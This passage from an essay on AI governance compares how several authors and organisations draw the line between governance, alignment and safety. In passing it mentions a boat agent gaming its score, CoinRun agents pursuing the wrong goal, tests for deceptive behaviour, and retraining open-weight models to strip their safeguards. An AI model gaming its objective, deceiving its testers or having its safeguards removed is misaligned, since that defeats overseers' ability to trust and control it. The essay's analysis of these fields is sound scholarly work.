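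The chapter also contains evidence against that reading. Dafoe observed that researchers in "AGI safety" had started with thought experiments about superintelligence and gradually added experiments on existing systems. He recommended that AI governance take a similar course and look for solutions to present problems that would still be useful in extreme cases. The comparison suggests that he did not regard safety as a branch of governance.

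*The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues, opens with Dafoe's chapter and also includes "Aligned with Whom? Direct and Social Goals for AI Systems", by Anton Korinek and a co-author. The second chapter is about whose goals an AI system should serve, the part of alignment that Dafoe had treated as a political question since his Boston talk.

### What the missing qualifier changed

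The shorter sentence is easier to misread. The forum reader who took it to cover the whole problem of AI risk was commenting on the 2020 essay, which omitted the dimensions. Restoring them might not have helped much, because "focusing on" only sets an emphasis. The 2018 agenda gave readers a clearer guide on the next page, where Dafoe contrasted work on how AI is built with work on the institutions around it. He did not repeat that contrast in the essay or in the introduction to the handbook chapter. Someone who reads the sentence alone, in a syllabus or on a website, sees neither the dimensions nor the contrast.

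Matthijs Maas, whom Dafoe thanked in the agenda, collected the wordings side by side in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023). His appendix also contains a definition of "AI strategy research" that closely matches the one from 2017. It lists the same five dimensions as the agenda, but introduces them with "including", which makes them only examples. The agenda's "focusing on" is a little stricter, so the 2018 definition was narrower than both the one it probably came from and the one that succeeded it in 2020.

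Another definition in Maas's collection avoids the difficulty by making AI governance the study of the norms, policies and institutions that can help humanity through the same transition. The transition is the field's purpose, but its subject is limited to those means, which do not include methods for aligning a system.

The most inclusive definition in the collection covers finding and enforcing norms "for AI developers and AI systems themselves to follow". Enforcing norms on developers requires inspectors and penalties, but getting an AI system to follow them is at least partly an alignment problem, so this definition brings some alignment research into governance. However, the wording is not Dafoe's, and it doesn't depend on the sentence about navigating a transition.

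Maas knew of all these versions but did not adopt one that includes technical alignment. He defined the field as the study and shaping of governance systems that affect AI, in ways that help the world choose what role advanced AI should have and get through the transition. The word "shaping" includes people who practise governance as well as those who study it, and "choose" leaves open the possibility that the world will limit advanced AI or do without it. But the field, as he defined it, still studies norms, laws and institutions.

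Maas had a practical reason for taking terms seriously. In the 1990s, American export rules set a threshold for "high-performance computers" at 195 million operations a second, and officials had to update it six times within a decade as ordinary computers improved. Maas called this "governance misspecification", in which lawmakers write down a stand-in for what they care about and the stand-in stops matching it, much as the boat agent's score did not match winning the race. A loose definition of a research field does less damage, since nobody is fined for falling outside it. Still, a foundation that invited applications using only the navigation sentence could expect some from people who design reward functions.

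Maas gave alignment a more definite place in his companion review, *Advanced AI governance* (2023). He divided the literature into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that recommends policies. The first group includes research on "technical parameters", facts about AI that the right policy depends on, such as how difficult alignment is and whether existing research agendas are likely to solve it. He also wrote of alignment's "dedicated research field". This is very close to the input reading, since governance researchers want to know the value of a parameter that alignment researchers are trying to change.

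He did not insist on a strict boundary. He included work if it helped with some part of the governance problem, even studies of other technologies by people with no interest in advanced AI. So an alignment paper's presence in his bibliography doesn't settle which field it belongs to.

### Governance inside alignment

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) started from alignment rather than governance. *AI Alignment* surveys alignment research and divides it into forward alignment, which means making a system aligned through training, and backward alignment, which means gathering evidence about how well aligned the system is and governing it appropriately. Each half has two areas, and governance is one of the four.

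The first area, learning from feedback, could give the boat agent a better objective, for instance by asking people which of two races they preferred. The second, learning under distribution shift, aims to keep a system on the right goal when conditions differ from those in training. Ji and colleagues give the example of CoinRun, a game in which agents learned to run to the end of each level and often ignored the coin when testers moved it. The agents were still good at the game but pursued the wrong goal, even though the reward was correct.

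The third area, assurance, covers tests of a system and attempts to understand what it has learned. The fourth, governance, covers what governments, companies and outside bodies do about AI risks, including international arrangements and rules for open-source models. Under this scheme, retraining the boat agent and deciding whether anyone may sell it are both alignment work.

Taken literally, this arrangement and the inclusive reading cannot both be right unless the two fields are identical. If *A* is alignment and *G* is governance, then

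*A* ⊆ *G* and *G* ⊆ *A* together imply *A* = *G*.

Dafoe clearly didn't regard governance and alignment as identical, and neither do Ji and colleagues, who present governance as a quarter of alignment. They use "governance" more narrowly than he did. They are mostly interested in governing systems to avoid worsening the risks of misalignment, whereas his field also covers unemployment, surveillance and war. Ji and colleagues point out that misuse and negligence are separate sources of risk. The governance they include in alignment is therefore only part of what Dafoe meant by the term, although they are not entirely consistent, since they also describe governance practices as managing AI risks in general.

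Alignment and governance results are of little use without each other, so a survey of alignment needs a chapter on governance, much as a governance agenda needs one on safety. Ji and colleagues go further by stating that alignment research and practice consists of four areas, one of which is governance. Dafoe's agenda doesn't state as directly that governance research includes alignment, so the survey is a better example of one field explicitly absorbing the other.

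Later writers adopted the division but changed what it meant. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) defines backward alignment as changing a trained model's parameters during or after deployment, and its examples include safety evaluations and governance frameworks. These examples fit the definition badly because neither evaluations nor governance frameworks change a model's parameters. A regulator's order might lead a company to retrain its model, but a hostile newspaper article might do the same without being a form of alignment.

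*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines backward alignment more loosely, to include monitoring, adversarial evaluation and governance controls that reduce harm from imperfectly aligned systems. This version is more coherent, but it stretches the word "alignment" to cover measures that matter most when alignment has failed. The paper initially classifies governance as alignment but then analyzes only training and design methods, which suggests that the broad label added little to the analysis.

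"Safety" has widened in a similar way. Maas's collection has an entry for "AGI safety and governance practices", meaning the internal policies, processes and organisational structures a laboratory uses to try to reduce risk. Under the agenda's definitions, all of these would be governance, because none is a technical method for building a safe system. Some researchers also treat safety as "sociotechnical", meaning that it depends on people and organisations as well as on the machine. For example, if a hospital's diagnostic system is only as safe as the staff who check its answers, training those staff is safety work. On that view, the division in note 56 no longer holds, because safety now includes part of governance rather than the reverse.

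### Technical work that serves governance

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". This work doesn't fit neatly into a simple split between engineers and policymakers. By AI governance they mean the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, which is close to the descriptive sense in Dafoe's slides.

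Reuel and colleagues describe three ways in which technical work can help. It can show where governance is needed, for example by tracking progress in video generation to predict a rise in deepfakes. It can help officials choose between policies, such as requiring developers to register or requiring them to disclose information. It can also make new policies possible. Better ways of testing a model without access to its internal workings, for instance, would let more independent auditors check it. They offer a parallel from finance, where regulators and banks already use software for supervision and compliance.

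Their catalogue has six headings, which they call capacities. Suppose a law allows a company to release a powerful model only if it passes a safety test. Someone has to design a test that measures the danger (assessment) and let outsiders run it without revealing the company's secrets to them (access). The outsiders then need proof that the company is releasing the same model they tested (verification), and the company has to stop thieves from copying it (security). Engineers must turn the law's general language into a technical standard (operationalisation). The regulator also has to know which companies are building such models (ecosystem monitoring).

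Legislators can easily pass a law like this before the technical parts exist. Reuel and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden signals that identify text or images as AI-generated. Policymakers in several countries liked the idea, although it was unclear whether current methods were good enough for their purposes or would keep working as AI improved. Reuel and colleagues also warn against expecting too much from technical tools. A device that monitors AI chips to enforce a treaty could be used to spy on people doing legitimate work, and some questions, such as which countries get a say in international decisions, have no technical answer.

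*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, by Reuel and colleagues, includes technical work in AI governance but leaves alignment outside. It distinguishes technical AI governance from AI safety and alignment because technical AI governance does not aim directly at making AI systems safer. Dafoe's agenda never limited governance to non-technical work, but some of his colleagues did so informally. One of them, Markus Anderljung, said in 2020 that his favourite definition of governance was all the non-technical work on AI risk. He is also one of the paper's 33 authors. That did not commit him to every part of it, but his earlier definition is hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

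In a few cases, Reuel and colleagues also cross the boundary in note 56. If a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A method that makes the safeguards hard to remove contributes to reliability and security, which the agenda counts as AI safety. Reuel and colleagues include such methods because they would give governments an alternative to banning publication. They include work that directly improves a system's safety when it also supports governance. They therefore sort by purpose, and one method can serve two purposes, whereas Dafoe's "exclusive" categories require each method to belong to only one. They say their own capacities are neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

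Reuel and colleagues describe the 2018 agenda as focused mainly on social and political challenges. This understates its technical content, since the section on the technical landscape fills more than a third of its pages and Dafoe already asks for measurements of computing power and ways to verify agreements. They named an idea that was partly present in 2018 and listed its problems in detail.

The table shows how much a piece of work's label depends on the classification scheme. Some entries are inferences, because none of these writers classified exactly these four examples.

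| Work | Dafoe, 2018 | Ji and colleagues | Reuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on people's feedback | AI safety | Forward alignment | Outside governance |
| Designing a test for deceptive behaviour | Probably AI safety, with results that governance needs | Backward alignment | Technical AI governance |
| Passing a law that requires the test | AI governance | Backward alignment | AI governance |
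| Helping workers whose jobs AI has replaced | AI governance | Probably outside alignment | AI governance |

All three schemes place training outside governance. The test is the hardest to classify because it is technical work that produces information about a system rather than a safer system. An alignment researcher can use that information to improve the training, and a regulator can use it to block a release.

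### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Dafoe's agenda listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a place for safety research. MIRI began with technical work on safety and alignment, and later set up a technical governance team. The team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes MIRI's mission in terms very like Dafoe's. MIRI aims to make it more likely that humanity can "safely navigate the transition" to a world with AI smarter than people.

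That mission covers an organisation that has done both alignment research and governance research, so the phrase leaves the relation between the two largely open. A sentence about navigation can describe the purpose of both fields, and it defines governance only if something else in the text narrows it.

This agenda narrows the definition because of MIRI's view of the technical problem. MIRI holds that nobody knows how to ensure that advanced AI systems have goals compatible with human survival, and that the world is on course to build such systems anyway. It concludes that people should not build AI that could cause extinction until they have good reason to expect a good outcome. The research questions are about how to bring about this restraint and what might happen without it. One group of questions covers how likely a "Threat of Sabotage" regime is, how to make it more stable, and what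 agreements could do. In such a regime, states deter one another's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them.

MIRI thus places alignment alongside governance. The main fact a governance researcher needs about alignment is that the problem is unsolved. MIRI's policy follows largely from that, so its agenda is unusually dependent on a technical premise. If someone found an inexpensive and reliable alignment method, much of the case for stopping would disappear, though the dangers of misuse and war would remain. Dafoe's agenda would need less revision because it left open how difficult safety would be.

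GovAI has kept Dafoe's phrase but changed whom it aims to help. When it relaunched as a non-profit, it said its purpose was "helping humanity navigate the transition", which it planned to do by bringing together researchers from around the world. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that the mission was to help "decision-makers" navigate the transition, through analysis and by training people for the institutions that need them. This wording excludes alignment research more clearly than the 2018 list of dimensions did, because someone who aligns a model helps humanity through the transition without advising a minister or a chief executive.

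GovAI may not have intended the new wording to redefine the field, since an organisation's mission can be narrower than its subject, but its work matches that wording. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025, and its main workstreams were risk management, threat modelling, American policy, the economics of AI, regulation of the most advanced models, and the governance of AI agents, none of which is alignment research. On its website, GovAI lists four main questions, about responsible development, regulation, international governance and access to computing power, with security threats as the central focus.

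Some of this research is still quite technical. Luca Righetti of GovAI worked out how to convert tests of a model's biological knowledge into an estimate of risk. In one scenario, AI helps an additional 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and plan an attack. Righetti estimated that this might raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The estimate concerns what people could do with a capable model. A model that faithfully carried out an attacker's wishes would be more dangerous because it was aligned with its user in the narrow sense.

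In other work that GovAI highlights in the report, Alan Chan and colleagues made the division between the fields explicit. They proposed "agent infrastructure", meaning shared technical systems outside AI agents that shape how the agents deal with other people and institutions. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy goods with a stolen card. An alignment method might make the agent refuse, but it cannot assure the shop that a particular person will answer for the purchase if the agent complies. A protocol that ties each agent to an identified user could do that, perhaps by extending the systems people already use to log in to websites. The protocol is software, as alignment methods are, but it belongs to the context in which people use AI, where Dafoe located governance in 2018.

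Dafoe's post at Google DeepMind, Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, covers both testing and policy. Combining them makes practical sense, because a company that finds a dangerous ability in a model has to decide quickly whether to release the model, and one person can connect the finding to the decision. The title lists safety and governance separately, which would be redundant if governance already included safety. This is weak evidence about the fields, since companies choose job titles for many reasons and testing what a model can do is not the same as aligning it.
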